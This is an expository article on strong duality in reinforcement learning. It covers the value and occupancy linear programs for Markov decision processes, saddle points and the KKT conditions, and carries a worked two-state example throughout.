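# Strong duality and the saddle-point formulation of reinforcement learning

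## What do Markov decision processes, linear programs and duality mean?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning about choosing actions over time to collect as much reward as possible. Its standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP, in which each action brings an immediate reward and also affects the situation in which the next action is chosen. Finding the best way to act in an MDP can be written as a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. Every linear program is paired with another, called its dual, and if either has an optimal value, the other has the same one. This equality is called strong duality. Because of it, the search for good behaviour can also be treated as a game between two players, one adjusting estimates of future reward and the other adjusting the actions. A solution of this game is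 a saddle point.

### Markov decision processes

A finite Markov decision process (MDP) has finitely many states and actions. Each pair of a state s and an action a has a reward r(s,a) and transition probabilities P(s'|s,a). The MDP also has a starting distribution μ0 over the states and a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1. At each step, a decision-maker in state s picks an action a, receives the reward r(s,a) and moves to state s' with probability P(s'|s,a), and this continues forever. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t.

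Planning in an MDP assumes that P and r are known, whereas a reinforcement learner usually has to work from sampled transitions, each recording a state, an action, the reward and the next state (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). Duality is a property of the MDP itself, so the mathematics starts from known P and r, and sampling matters only when we turn to algorithms.

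A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, regardless of what happened earlier. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026), letting the choice depend on the whole history does not improve the best attainable result, and in a finite MDP at least one optimal policy is deterministic.

The value function V^π gives, for each state s, the expected discounted reward from starting in s and following π:

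V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ·r(s₁,a₁) + γ²·r(s₂,a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

V*(s) is the largest value that any policy attains from s. One policy attains the maximum from all states at once, a theorem that Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, credit to Bellman and Dreyfus. To compare policies by a single number, average the value function over the starting states and rescale:

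J(π) = (1−γ)·μ0·V^π,

where μ0·V is short for the sum of μ0(s)·V(s) over the states. This is the normalised return. The discount weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), so the factor 1−γ turns the total into a weighted average of the rewards along the way, and J(π) always lies between the smallest and the largest reward in the MDP.

For a fixed policy, the value of a state equals the average, over the policy's actions, of the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. That makes one linear equation per state, and ordinary linear algebra solves them. From V^π one gets the advantage of an action,

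r(s,a) + γ·E[V^π(next state)] − V^π(s),

which is the gain from taking a once in state s and following π afterwards. A positive advantage anywhere means that the policy leaves room for improvement.

The best value function satisfies an equation of its own, the Bellman optimality equation:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ·E[V(next state)] }, for every state s.

Replacing V with another function V′ on the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation changes its value in any state by at most γ times the largest difference between V and V′, because the value function is multiplied by γ there. When γ is below 1, the right-hand side is therefore a contraction, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point, which is V*. Any policy that picks, in every state, an action that attains the maximum for V* is optimal.

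### A two-state example

Take two states, A and B, with discount 1/2 and equal starting probabilities. Staying in A pays 1 and staying in B pays 3. Moving to the other state pays 0, and both actions always succeed. The optimality equations are

V(A) = max{ 1 + V(A)/2, V(B)/2 }
V(B) = max{ 3 + V(B)/2, V(A)/2 }.

Suppose staying is best in B. Then V(B) = 3 + V(B)/2, so V(B) = 6, and moving from A is worth 6/2 = 3. If V(A) = 3, staying in A for one step is worth 1 + 3/2 = 2.5, which is less than 3, so the first equation holds. Moving from B is worth 3/2 = 1.5, which is less than 6, so the second equation holds too. Since the equations have only one solution, V*(A) = 3 and V*(B) = 6, and the best policy is to move from A and stay in B. Its normalised return is ½·(½·3 + ½·6) = 2.25.

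With two actions in each of two states there are four policies that do not randomise, few enough to check by hand.

| Action in A | Action in B | V^π(A) | V^π(B) | J(π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| move | stay | 3 | 6 | 2.25 |
| stay | move | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| move | move | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under "stay in both", moving from A has a positive advantage, 6/2 − 2 = 1, so the policy is not the best. Under "move from A, stay in B", staying in A has advantage −0.5 and moving from B has advantage −4.5, so no advantage is positive.

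Starting from V = (0, 0), with the value of A listed first, repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the optimality equation gives (1, 3), then (1.5, 4.5), then (2.25, 5.25). The largest error falls from 6 to 3 to 1.5 to 0.75, halving each time as expected from a contraction with discount 1/2.

### Why the problem looks hard as stated

Maximising J(π) over policies is an optimisation problem of an unfriendly sort. Optimisers like to maximise concave functions, those whose value halfway between two points is never below the average of the two end values, because climbing such a function cannot end on a false peak. J is not concave in π. In the two-state example, let the policy always move from A and stay in B with probability b. Solving the linear equations for V^π gives

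J = 4.5·b / (3 − b),

which is 0 at b = 0 and 2.25 at b = 1, with an average of 1.125. At b = 1/2 it is only 0.9. The reason is that a long run of rewards in B requires staying again and again, so the probabilities multiply.

Agarwal and colleagues use a small example to prove that a policy's value is not, in general, a concave function of its action probabilities. In their MDP, the agent receives a positive reward r only if it chooses the right action in two successive states, so a policy's value is r times the product of two probabilities. A policy that chooses the right action with probability 3/4 in both states has value 9r/16, and one that chooses it with probability 1/4 in both has value r/16. The policy halfway between them chooses it with probability 1/2 in both states and has value 4r/16, which is below their average of 5r/16.

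The set of value functions that policies produce can also be non-convex. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) plots the values of 50,000 random policies for each of four two-state MDPs and describes the resulting shapes as complex polytopes (bodies with flat sides) in which V* is the one corner that dominates all other points. In the example here, the attainable pairs (V(A), V(B)) fill two triangles that touch at a single point. One has corners (0, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 4), and the other has corners (2, 4), (2, 6) and (3, 6). No policy has the values (2.5, 3.5), which lie halfway between those of the worthwhile policy, (3, 6), and those of "stay in A, leave B", (2, 1).

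Agarwal and colleagues prove that, when a policy has a separate parameter for every state and action, several gradient methods reach a global optimum even though J is not concave. They conclude that the missing concavity is not the fundamental obstacle, and they attribute poor results to insufficient exploration of the states. But such proofs need other methods, because the tools of convex optimisation do not apply to J directly.

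The Bellman optimality equation is nonlinear because it contains a maximum over actions. If we knew the best action in each state, it would become a linear system, but the number of possible combinations of actions grows exponentially with the number of states. With 50 states and two actions in each, there are already more than 10^15 deterministic policies. The maximum can instead be replaced with linear inequalities. A number is at least as large as the maximum of several others exactly when it is at least as large as each of them, so, as Van Roy (2025) observes in *Linear Programming*, one inequality with a maximum is equivalent to one linear inequality per action. This equivalence and a change of variables that Belomestny and colleagues describe as the hidden convexity of MDPs motivate the search for a linear formulation.

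### Linear programs and their duals

In a linear program one seeks the smallest or largest value of a linear function over all points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities or equations. Here is a small one that has nothing to do with MDPs. A farmer mixes oats, at 2 per kilo, with beans, at 3 per kilo. Both contain one unit of protein per kilo. Oats contain one unit of iron per kilo and beans contain three. The herd needs at least 4 units of protein and 6 of iron. With x₁ kilos of oats and x₂ of beans, the problem is to

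minimise 2x₁ + 3x₂
subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4, x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 6, x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0.

The permitted mixtures, or feasible points, form a region with straight edges, and the lowest cost is at one of its corners. The corners are (0, 4), (3, 1) and (6, 0), with costs of 12, 9 and 12, so the best mixture is 3 kilos of oats and 1 of beans.

Listing corners is impractical in large programs, but we can also confirm that 9 is the minimum by combining the requirements. Multiplying the protein requirement by 3/2 and the iron requirement by 1/2, then adding them, gives 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 6 + 3 = 9. The left-hand side is the cost, so every feasible mixture costs at least 9. Other multipliers give other lower bounds, and finding the multipliers that give the highest bound is itself a linear program, called the dual.

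Bludov (2026), in *Linear Duality and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems*, states the general pair in a convenient form. The original or primal program is to

minimise c·x subject to aᵢ·x ≥ bᵢ for i = 1, …, m,

and the dual is to

maximise λ₁b₁ + … + λₘbₘ subject to λᵢ ≥ 0 for all i and λ₁a₁ + … + λₘaₘ = c.

Each constraint of the primal gets one multiplier λᵢ in the dual. In the feed example, the conditions x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 are constraints too, and their multipliers in the best solution are 0. The other two multipliers behave like prices. For example, raising the protein requirement from 4 to 5 changes the cheapest mixture to 4.5 kilos of oats and half a kilo of beans, and raises the cost by 3/2, to 10.5.

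Weak duality is the statement that no dual value exceeds a primal value. The proof takes one line: for any feasible x and λ,

c·x = Σ λᵢ(aᵢ·x) ≥ Σ λᵢbᵢ.

The equality holds because Σ λᵢaᵢ = c, and the inequality holds because λᵢ ≥ 0 and aᵢ·x ≥ bᵢ. The difference between the two sides is the sum of each multiplier times the slack of its constraint, Σ λᵢ(aᵢ·x − bᵢ), where the slack is the amount by which x exceeds the requirement. With 4 kilos of oats and 1 of beans, the cost is 11 and both requirements have slack 1, so the cost is 3/2 + 1/2 = 2 above the bound.

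The difference is zero exactly when every product is zero, meaning that each constraint either holds with equality or has multiplier 0. This condition is called complementary slackness. If feasible x and λ satisfy it, their values are equal, so both are optimal by weak duality.

Strong duality adds that such a pair always exists if the program has an optimum. If either program has an optimal value, both do, and the difference between the two values, called the duality gap, is zero. This is the hard half to prove, and Bludov attributes the difficulty to finding a complementary pair. One argument starts from an optimal x*, where no direction of movement lowers the cost while respecting the constraints that hold with equality there. By Farkas's lemma, c is therefore a combination of the vectors aᵢ of those constraints, with nonnegative weights. Those weights, with zeros for all the other constraints,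 form the required λ. In the feed example, the combination is (2, 3) = 3/2·(1, 1) + 1/2·(1, 3).

### The Lagrangian, saddle points and the KKT conditions

Linear duality has been close to game theory from its early days. Bludov's account of the history starts from a 1947 note by John von Neumann and goes on to work by Gale, Kuhn and Tucker and by Dantzig on the relation between linear programs and two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The link is a function called the Lagrangian, which moves the constraints into the objective:

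L(x,λ) = c·x + Σ λᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢ·x), with λᵢ ≥ 0.

L can be treated as the payoff of a game in which an x-player picks x to make L small and a λ-player picks λ to make it large. If x violates a constraint, the λ-player can make L arbitrarily large by raising that constraint's multiplier. If x is feasible, the λ-player can do no better than L = c·x. So when the x-player commits first, the outcome is the optimal value of the primal program. When the λ-player commits first, the x-player can make L arbitrarily low unless Σ λᵢaᵢ = c, in which case L = Σ λᵢbᵢ, so the outcome is the optimal value of the dual. Weak duality means that committing first is never an advantage, and strong duality means that the order doesn't change the outcome.

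A saddle point is a pair (x*, λ*) from which neither player gains by deviating alone:

L(x*, λ) ≤ L(x*, λ*) ≤ L(x, λ*) for all x and all λ ≥ 0.

A saddle point exists if and only if strong duality holds and both programs attain their optimal values, and L at the saddle point equals that common value (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026, *Mathematics of Data Science*). For the feed problem, the saddle point is x* = (3, 1) with multipliers 3/2 on protein, 1/2 on iron and 0 on the rest. At these multipliers the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ in L are zero, so L equals 9 for every x. The right-hand inequality then holds with equality everywhere, so the best multipliers alone do not determine the best mixture. Feasibility and complementary slackness are also needed.

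These requirements are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. Bandeira and colleagues write them for a general problem, to minimise f(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0, where f and the gᵢ are differentiable. Leaving out equality constraints, they are:

- x is feasible: gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i.
- The multipliers are nonnegative: λᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.
- Complementary slackness holds: λᵢ·gᵢ(x) = 0 for every i.
- The Lagrangian is stationary in x: ∇f(x) + Σ λᵢ∇gᵢ(x) = 0.

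In a linear program the last condition becomes Σ λᵢaᵢ = c, which is part of dual feasibility. The KKT conditions for linear programs are therefore feasibility in both programs plus complementary slackness, and they hold exactly at the optimal pairs. For convex problems in general, *Lagrange Multipliers and Duality with Applications to Constrained Support Vector Machine* (2025) proves that the KKT conditions imply strong duality, and that under strong duality every pair of optimal solutions satisfies them and is a saddle point. Bandeira and colleagues call multipliers of this kind a dual certificate. Finding the solution may take a lot of computation, but checking the certificate usually takes only a few matrix-vector multiplications.

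Outside linear programming, strong duality can fail unless further conditions hold. For example, the nonconvex problem of minimising −x² subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 has optimal value −1, but for any choice of multipliers the Lagrangian falls without limit as x grows, so the dual gives no useful bound and the gap is infinite. For convex problems, a standard sufficient condition for strong duality is Slater's condition, which requires a point that satisfies the equality constraints and strictly satisfies the inequality constraints. Without it, a convex problem can have a zero gap but no saddle point. For example, minimising x subject to x² ≤ 0 has optimal value 0, because only x = 0 is feasible. For λ > 0, the minimum of x + λx² is −1/(4λ), which approaches 0 as λ grows but never reaches it, so the gap is zero but no multiplier is optimal and there is no saddle point. A linear program with a finite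 optimal value always has a zero gap and a saddle point, even without a Slater point.

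## How can finding the best policy be written as a linear program?

Replacing the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation with one inequality per action makes the problem linear, but values far above the maximum also satisfy the inequalities. The program therefore minimizes a linear function of V, which lowers V until it equals the maximum.

### The value program

Write T for the Bellman operator, which turns a function V into the right-hand side of the optimality equation:

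(TV)(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ·E[V(next state)] }.

V* is the only function with V = TV. The inequalities ask for less, namely V ≥ TV in every state, and every V that satisfies them lies on or above V*. The reason is that T is monotone: if V ≥ V′ in every state, then TV ≥ TV′, because T averages the next state's value with nonnegative weights and then takes a maximum. Applying T again and again to both sides of V ≥ TV gives

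V ≥ TV ≥ T²V ≥ T³V ≥ …,

and this sequence converges to V* because T is a contraction. V* itself satisfies the inequalities, so it is the smallest function that does, in all states at once.

Ying and Zhu (2020), in *A note on optimization formulations of Markov decision processes*, reach the same conclusion, that any feasible V is at least V* in every state, without iterating. They use only the constraints for the optimal actions. V* satisfies these with equality, so subtracting shows that the difference V − V* in any state is at least γ times its average over the next states. Let m be the smallest difference in any state. Then m ≥ γm, and since γ < 1, m ≥ 0.

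This is why one minimises although the goal is to collect as much reward as possible. A feasible V is an upper bound on what any policy can earn from each state, and the lowest such bound is the amount that the best policy does earn. Maximising V would give no finite answer. Adding a constant c > 0 to a feasible V raises the left-hand side of every constraint by c and the right-hand side by only γc, so V can grow without limit. The value program is therefore to

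minimise (1−γ)·μ0·V
subject to V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ·E[V(next state)] for every s and a.

For the two-state example, this means to

minimise ¼·V(A) + ¼·V(B)
subject to
V(A) ≥ 1 + ½·V(A) (stay in A)
V(A) ≥ ½·V(B) (move from A)
V(B) ≥ 3 + ½·V(B) (stay in B)
V(B) ≥ ½·V(A) (move from B).

The third constraint requires V(B) ≥ 6, and the second then requires V(A) ≥ 3. The minimum is at (3, 6), where the objective is 2.25, the normalised return of the best policy. Only the constraints for moving from A and staying in B hold with equality there, and these are the best policy's actions.

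Ying and Zhu draw this for an MDP with two states and two actions. The feasible functions lie above V* and the values that policies attain lie below it, so the two regions meet only at V*. In the example, the feasible region has a second corner at (12, 6). Both constraints for state B hold with equality there, but neither constraint for state A does, so the corner does not determine an action in A and does not correspond to any policy.

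V* is the smallest feasible V in every state, so, as Van Roy notes, any positive weights in the objective give the same solution. Van Roy calls these state-relevance weights. If a state has zero weight, V* is still a solution but may not be the only one. For example, if the process always starts in B, the objective is ½·V(B), and every V(A) between 3 and 12 is optimal.

### The occupancy program

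To find the dual, move all the V terms in the constraint for the pair (s,a) to the left:

V(s) − γ·Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a)·V(s') ≥ r(s,a).

Each constraint gets a nonnegative multiplier d(s,a), and the dual maximises the sum of the multipliers times the right-hand sides, which are the rewards. The dual also requires that, for each variable V(s), the multipliers times its coefficients add up to its coefficient in the objective, (1−γ)μ0(s). V(s) has coefficient 1 in the constraints for its own actions. It also has coefficient −γP(s|s',a') in the constraint for every pair (s',a') that can lead to s. The result is the occupancy program:

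maximise Σ d(s,a)·r(s,a)
subject to Σ_a d(s,a) = (1−γ)·μ0(s) + γ·Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a')·d(s',a') for every s,
and d(s,a) ≥ 0 for every s and a.

The equations are the flow constraints. So far d is only a list of multipliers, but one can also arrive at the same program by counting visits. The occupancy measure of a policy π is

d^π(s,a) = (1−γ)·Σ_t γ^t·Pr(s_t = s and a_t = a).

If the process ended with probability 1−γ after each step, d^π(s,a) would be the probability that the last step was action a in state s.

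The return J(π) is (1−γ) times the expected sum of γ^t·r(s_t,a_t). Grouping the terms by state and action instead of by time gives J(π) = Σ d^π(s,a)·r(s,a), the objective of the occupancy program. The flow constraints come from separating the first step from the rest. The process starts in s with probability μ0(s), which contributes (1−γ)μ0(s) to the mass at s. At any later time, it came from some pair (s',a') one step earlier, when the discount weight was 1/γ times as large. Summing over those earlier pairs gives the second term, so the mass at a state equals the starting mass plus the discounted inflow.

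The flow constraints force the d(s,a) to sum to 1, so the program needs no separate constraint to make d a probability distribution. If D is the sum of all the d(s,a), then summing the constraints over all s gives D = (1−γ) + γD, because the probabilities P(s|s',a') sum to 1 over s. Hence D = 1. Wang, Bowling and Schuurmans prove this as a lemma in *Dual Representations for Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning*. They also warn that d is not the long-run distribution of states and actions. In the two-state example, the best policy ends up in B forever, so its long-run distribution gives A no weight. But half of the runs start in A, and the occupancy measure gives A the weight ½·½ = ¼.

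The entries of each dual solution add up to 1 because the value program's objective includes the factor 1−γ. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* leave this factor out, so the entries add up to 1/(1−γ) instead, which would be 2 in the example. The policies are the same either way.

For n states and m actions, the value program has n variables and nm constraints, while its dual, the occupancy program, has nm variables and n equality constraints. *Linear programming formulation* concludes that the dual is generally more efficient to solve. *Linear Programming Methods* (2009), a set of course notes, expresses more doubt because the dual has fewer constraints but more variables.

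### From an occupancy back to a policy

Every policy gives a feasible d. The converse is also true: every feasible d is the occupancy measure of some policy, which one can read off by normalising within each state,

π(a|s) = d(s,a) / Σ_{a'} d(s,a').

To prove it, let d(s) be the total mass at s and substitute d(s,a) = d(s)·π(a|s) into the flow constraints. This leaves one equation per state,

d(s) = (1−γ)·μ0(s) + γ·Σ_{s'} P^π(s|s')·d(s'),

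where P^π(s|s') is the probability that π leads from s' to s in one step. The true state frequencies of π satisfy the same equations, because of the argument about the first step. It remains to show that the equations have only one solution. If two solutions differed by e(s), then e(s) would equal γ·Σ P^π(s|s')·e(s'), so the sum of the absolute values of e would be at most γ times itself and therefore zero. Hence d(s) is the frequency with which π visits s, and multiplying by π(a|s) gives d(s,a) back.

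The first half of this argument also applies to policies that choose actions based on the whole history. The visit frequencies of such a policy satisfy the flow constraints, and the formula turns them into a memoryless policy with the same frequencies and therefore the same return. This proves that remembering the past cannot improve the return in an MDP.

Because the objective equals J(π), a policy whose J(π) is within ε of the best corresponds to a feasible d whose objective value is within ε of the optimum, and conversely. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) states this result for problems with a fixed last step, where d has a separate distribution for each time step.

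The formula for π divides by zero in any state where d(s) = 0. This cannot happen if every state has a positive starting probability, since then d(s) ≥ (1−γ)μ0(s) > 0, and policies and feasible occupancies match one to one. Otherwise, π can choose any actions in the states it never visits without changing its occupancy measure. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) relies on this fact.

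The choice of action in states with zero occupancy doesn't affect the return from the given start, but it can lower the return from other states. If the process always starts in B, the optimal occupancy puts all its mass on staying in B, and the recovered policy may well stay in A, where it would earn 2 instead of 3. *Derman's book as inspiration* (Kallenberg, 2012) gives a worse case for the long-run average reward, where there is no discounting and the simple form of the program has no starting distribution. In an MDP with three states, the optimal solution puts all its mass on staying in the third state, which has a reward of 4 per step. The solution doesn't determine the actions in the other two states, and an arbitrary choice there can leave the process in the first state forever, with a reward of 2 per step.

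### Why the corners are deterministic policies

The feasible occupancies form a polytope because they satisfy linear constraints and are bounded (their entries are nonnegative and add up to 1). A linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner of a polytope, meaning a point that is not a mixture of two other feasible points. When every state has a positive starting probability, the corners are exactly the occupancies of deterministic policies.

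Suppose that d has more positive entries than there are states. The flow constraints give only one equation per state, so some nonzero change e to those entries leaves all the equations satisfied. For a small enough ε > 0, both d + εe and d − εe are feasible, and d lies halfway between them, so it is not a corner. A corner therefore has at most as many positive entries as there are states. Every state has positive mass, so it has at least one positive entry. Each state must then have exactly one, which makes the policy deterministic.

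For the other direction, suppose the occupancy d of a deterministic policy is a mixture of two feasible points. Both points must be zero wherever d is zero, because their entries cannot be negative. Both therefore put mass only on the actions that the policy takes, so both yield that policy, and by the correspondence both equal d.

Some deterministic policy is therefore optimal. If two corners are both optimal, so is every mixture of them, which is how optimal randomised policies arise.

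Here are the corners in the two-state example.

| Action in A | Action in B | d(A,stay) | d(A,move) | d(B,stay) | d(B,move) | Σ d·r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 2 |
| move | stay | 0 | ¼ | ¾ | 0 | 2.25 |
| stay | move | ¾ | 0 | 0 | ¼ | 0.75 |
| move | move | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |

The occupancy program itself is to

maximise d(A,stay) + 3·d(B,stay)
subject to
d(A,stay) + d(A,move) = ¼ + ½·[d(A,stay) + d(B,move)]
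d(B,stay) + d(B,move) = ¼ + ½·[d(B,stay) + d(A,move)],
with all four variables nonnegative.

Two equations in four unknowns leave two free variables, which we can take to be x = d(A,move) and z = d(B,move). Solving for the others gives d(A,stay) = ½ − 2x + z and d(B,stay) = ½ + x − 2z, and the objective becomes 2 + x − 5z. The feasible pairs (x, z) form a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (¼, 0), (0, ¼) and (½, ½), one for each row of the table. Since d(A,stay) cannot be negative, x ≤ ¼ + z/2, so the objective is at most 2.25 − 4.5z. Its maximum is therefore 2.25, at x = ¼ and z = 0. The value program has the same optimum, as strong duality requires.

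The occupancy program stays small even when it has too many corners to list. With 50 states and two actions in each, it has 100 variables and 50 equations.

Without discounting, corners match deterministic policies only under further conditions. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves the match for average costs, assuming that every policy eventually settles into a single set of states. The proof takes a policy that randomises in some state and treats each return to that state as a fresh draw between two policies, so the original policy's occupancy is a mixture of theirs. Without this assumption, the result can fail. Kallenberg gives a three-state example, using a larger linear program designed for such cases, in which an optimal corner puts weight ¼ on each of two actions in the same state.

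### The same return, now linear

The return J(π) is not concave in the policy π, but it is linear in d. In the two-state example, averaging the action probabilities of the best policy and the policy that moves in both states gives a policy with a return of 0.9, which is less than the average of their returns, 1.125.

Averaging the two occupancies instead gives d(A,move) = ⅜, d(B,stay) = ⅜ and d(B,move) = ¼. The return is 3·⅜ = 1.125, exactly the average of the two policies' returns. The policy recovered from this mixture stays in B with probability (⅜)/(⅝) = 0.6. This is above ½ because mixing occupancies, unlike mixing action probabilities, weights each policy by how often it visits the state, and the best policy has ¾ of its occupancy in B while the other has only ½.

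Ying and Zhu write d(s,a) as the mass at s times π(a|s), where the mass is a nonlinear function of π. They therefore describe policy gradient methods, which adjust π step by step to raise the return, as working on a nonlinear reparameterisation of the dual program. Rawat also contrasts policy parameters with occupancies in this way.

The change of variables also shows that every local maximum of J is a global maximum when every starting probability is positive. The return rises at a constant rate along the straight line from any suboptimal occupancy to an optimal one. The corresponding policies change continuously along that line, so every suboptimal policy has better policies arbitrarily close to it. J can still be hard to maximize by local search, because its slope can be very small.

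### Where the programs came from

Linear programs for this problem used visit frequencies from the beginning. Manne (1959), in the Cowles Foundation working paper *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, took as unknowns the joint probabilities of each state and decision over an infinite horizon, and proposed the method as an alternative to Bellman's functional equations. The published version, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* (1960), illustrated it with an inventory problem. Manne did not promise that the method would be faster, but considered the link between dynamic and linear programming interesting whatever its computational value. In the same issue of *Management Science*, *On the Optimality of Pure Strategies* used the properties of linear programs to prove that Manne's model has an optimal solution without randomisation, an early result related to the corner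 argument.

Manne's model concerned average reward. Kallenberg credits d'Epenoux with the discounted program and de Ghellinck with an average-reward formulation like Manne's, both also in 1960. Manne and de Ghellinck both assumed that every deterministic policy keeps returning to all states. The English version of d'Epenoux's paper, *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem*, presented the discounted case as combining Manne's linear programming with Ronald Howard's dynamic programming.

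Later work removed the assumption about the states. Denardo and Fox treated the general average-reward case in 1968, and Denardo's *On Linear Programming in a Markov Decision Problem* (1970) solved undiscounted problems by applying a simple linear program, repeatedly if necessary. According to Kallenberg, there was no satisfactory way to obtain optimal policies from the dual in the general case until Kallenberg's own 1979 work with Arie Hordijk.

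### A program for evaluating one policy

Linear programming can also find the return of a policy that someone has already chosen. Let Q^π(s,a) be the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s once and following π afterwards, so that the advantage of a is Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s). Nachum and Dai (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality*, describe a program over functions Q of states and actions, with π fixed:

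minimise (1−γ)·E[Q(s₀,a₀)]
subject to Q(s,a) ≥ r(s,a) + γ·E[Q(s',a')] for every s and a,

where s₀ comes from μ0, s' is the next state, and π picks a₀ and a'. The optimal value is J(π). The constraints contain no choice of action, because π has made it already, and the monotonicity argument works as before with an average over π's actions in place of the maximum.

For the policy "move from A, stay in B", the solution has Q(A,move) = 3 and Q(B,stay) = 6, and the objective is 2.25. Q(A,stay) can take any value of at least 2.5 and Q(B,move) any value of at least 1.5, because the policy never takes those actions, so neither entry appears in the objective or in another entry's constraint. Accordingly, Nachum and Dai claim that the solution equals Q^π only for the state-action pairs that π can reach.

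The dual of the Q program is to

maximise Σ d(s,a)·r(s,a)
subject to d(s,a) = π(a|s)·[(1−γ)·μ0(s) + γ·Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a')·d(s',a')] for every s and a,
and d(s,a) ≥ 0.

The dual of the Q program has one equation per state-action pair, whereas the occupancy program has one per state. The occupancy program therefore leaves room to choose a policy, but the dual's equations alone determine d, which must be d^π. In the example they give d(A,move) = ¼, d(B,stay) = ¾ and zero for the other two pairs, whatever the rewards are. Since the objective cannot affect the solution, Nachum and Dai replace the rewards with other functions of d that are easier to optimise from recorded data, and use the rewards only at the end to compute the return.

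## Why is the duality gap zero, and what do the optimality conditions say?

In the two-state example, the value program and the occupancy program both have the optimal value 2.25. The general theorem on linear programs guarantees this equality, but for MDPs there is also a short, direct proof that produces optimal solutions of both programs. The proof uses an exact formula for the difference between the two objectives at any pair of candidate solutions.

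### The gap identity

Take any function V of the states and any d that obeys the flow constraints. Multiply the flow constraint for each state s by V(s) and add the results over all states. The left-hand side becomes Σ d(s,a)·V(s). On the right-hand side, the starting mass contributes (1−γ)·μ0·V. The inflow contributes γ·Σ d(s,a)·E[V(next state)], because each pair (s,a) passes its mass on to the next states in proportion to their probabilities. Therefore

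(1−γ)·μ0·V = Σ d(s,a)·[V(s) − γ·E[V(next state)]].

Subtracting Σ d(s,a)·r(s,a) from both sides gives the gap identity:

(1−γ)·μ0·V − Σ d(s,a)·r(s,a) = Σ d(s,a)·slack(s,a),

where slack(s,a) = V(s) − r(s,a) − γ·E[V(next state)]. The left-hand side is the objective of the value program minus the objective of the occupancy program. If V is feasible and d is nonnegative, no term on the right can be negative, which proves weak duality again. But the identity also splits the difference into one contribution per state-action pair. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* proves the same formula for problems with a fixed last step, where V and d carry a time index and the V terms cancel from one step to the next.

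At V* = (3, 6), the slacks in the example are 3 − 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 for staying in A, 0 for moving from A, 0 for staying in B, and 6 − 0 − 1.5 = 4.5 for moving from B. Pairing V* with the occupancies of the four deterministic policies gives the following gaps.

| Action in A | Action in B | Σ d·slack | 2.25 − J(π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | ½·0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| move | stay | 0 | 0 |
| stay | move | ¾·0.5 + ¼·4.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
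| move | move | ½·0 + ½·4.5 = 2.25 | 2.25 |

"Always stay" spends half of its discounted time staying in A, and each unit of that time lowers its return by 0.5, so its return is 0.25 below the best.

The identity is useful even when V* is unknown. The constant function V = (6, 6) is feasible, since 6 is the largest reward divided by 1−γ, and its objective is 3. With the occupancy of "always stay", the only nonzero term is ½·(6 − 1 − 3) = 1, so "always stay" is at most 1 below the best return. Its true loss is 0.25, and the other 0.75 is the amount by which the objective at (6, 6) exceeds the optimum.

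### Two proofs that the gap is zero

V* satisfies every inequality of the value program, because it equals the maximum over actions in every state. Let π* be a greedy policy with respect to V*, meaning it takes only actions that attain this maximum. These actions have zero slack, and the occupancy of π* is zero on all others. Every term on the right of the gap identity is then zero, so V* and the occupancy of π* have the same objective value. By weak duality, no feasible V has a lower objective and no feasible d has a higher one, so both are optimal and the duality gap is zero.

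A complementary pair is hard to find in general, but here the Bellman optimality equation gives one. This requires V* to exist, which follows from the contraction argument because γ < 1.

The other proof cites the general strong duality theorem for linear programs. In *Boosting the Actor with Dual Critic*, Dai, Shaw and colleagues (2017) argue that the value program has a solution, so its dual has one too and their optimal values are equal. Instead of assuming a solution, we can check that the value program is feasible and bounded. The constant function equal to the largest reward divided by 1−γ is feasible, and the return of any policy is a lower bound on the objective. Nachum and Dai derive the general theorem from Fenchel-Rockafellar duality, which concerns convex functions and also applies when the objective is not linear. Ying and Zhu instead use von Neumann's minimax theorem to exchange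 the minimum over V and the maximum over d in the Lagrangian.

The direct proof gives more information about an ordinary MDP because it identifies the optimal solutions and shows that one of them comes from a deterministic policy. The general theorem uses only linearity, so it still applies under additional linear constraints on d, which may rule out a policy that is greedy with respect to V*.

### What "exact" means

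Calling the linear programs exact means that their optimal values equal each other and the best normalised return. It also means that every optimal d gives an optimal policy for the starting distribution μ0, even if d is not a corner of the feasible set.

Exactness also means that there is no relaxation error. A relaxation replaces a problem with an easier one that permits more solutions, and its error is the resulting change in the optimal value. If a bag holds 1 kilo and the only item weighs 2 kilos and is worth 2, the best load is worth 0, but a linear program that allows fractions of items would pack half of it for a value of 1. The value program is also a relaxation because it replaces V = TV with V ≥ TV, which admits infinitely many functions besides V*, but its minimum is still attained at V*. The occupancy program allows randomised policies, but these do not raise the maximum because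 some corner is always optimal.

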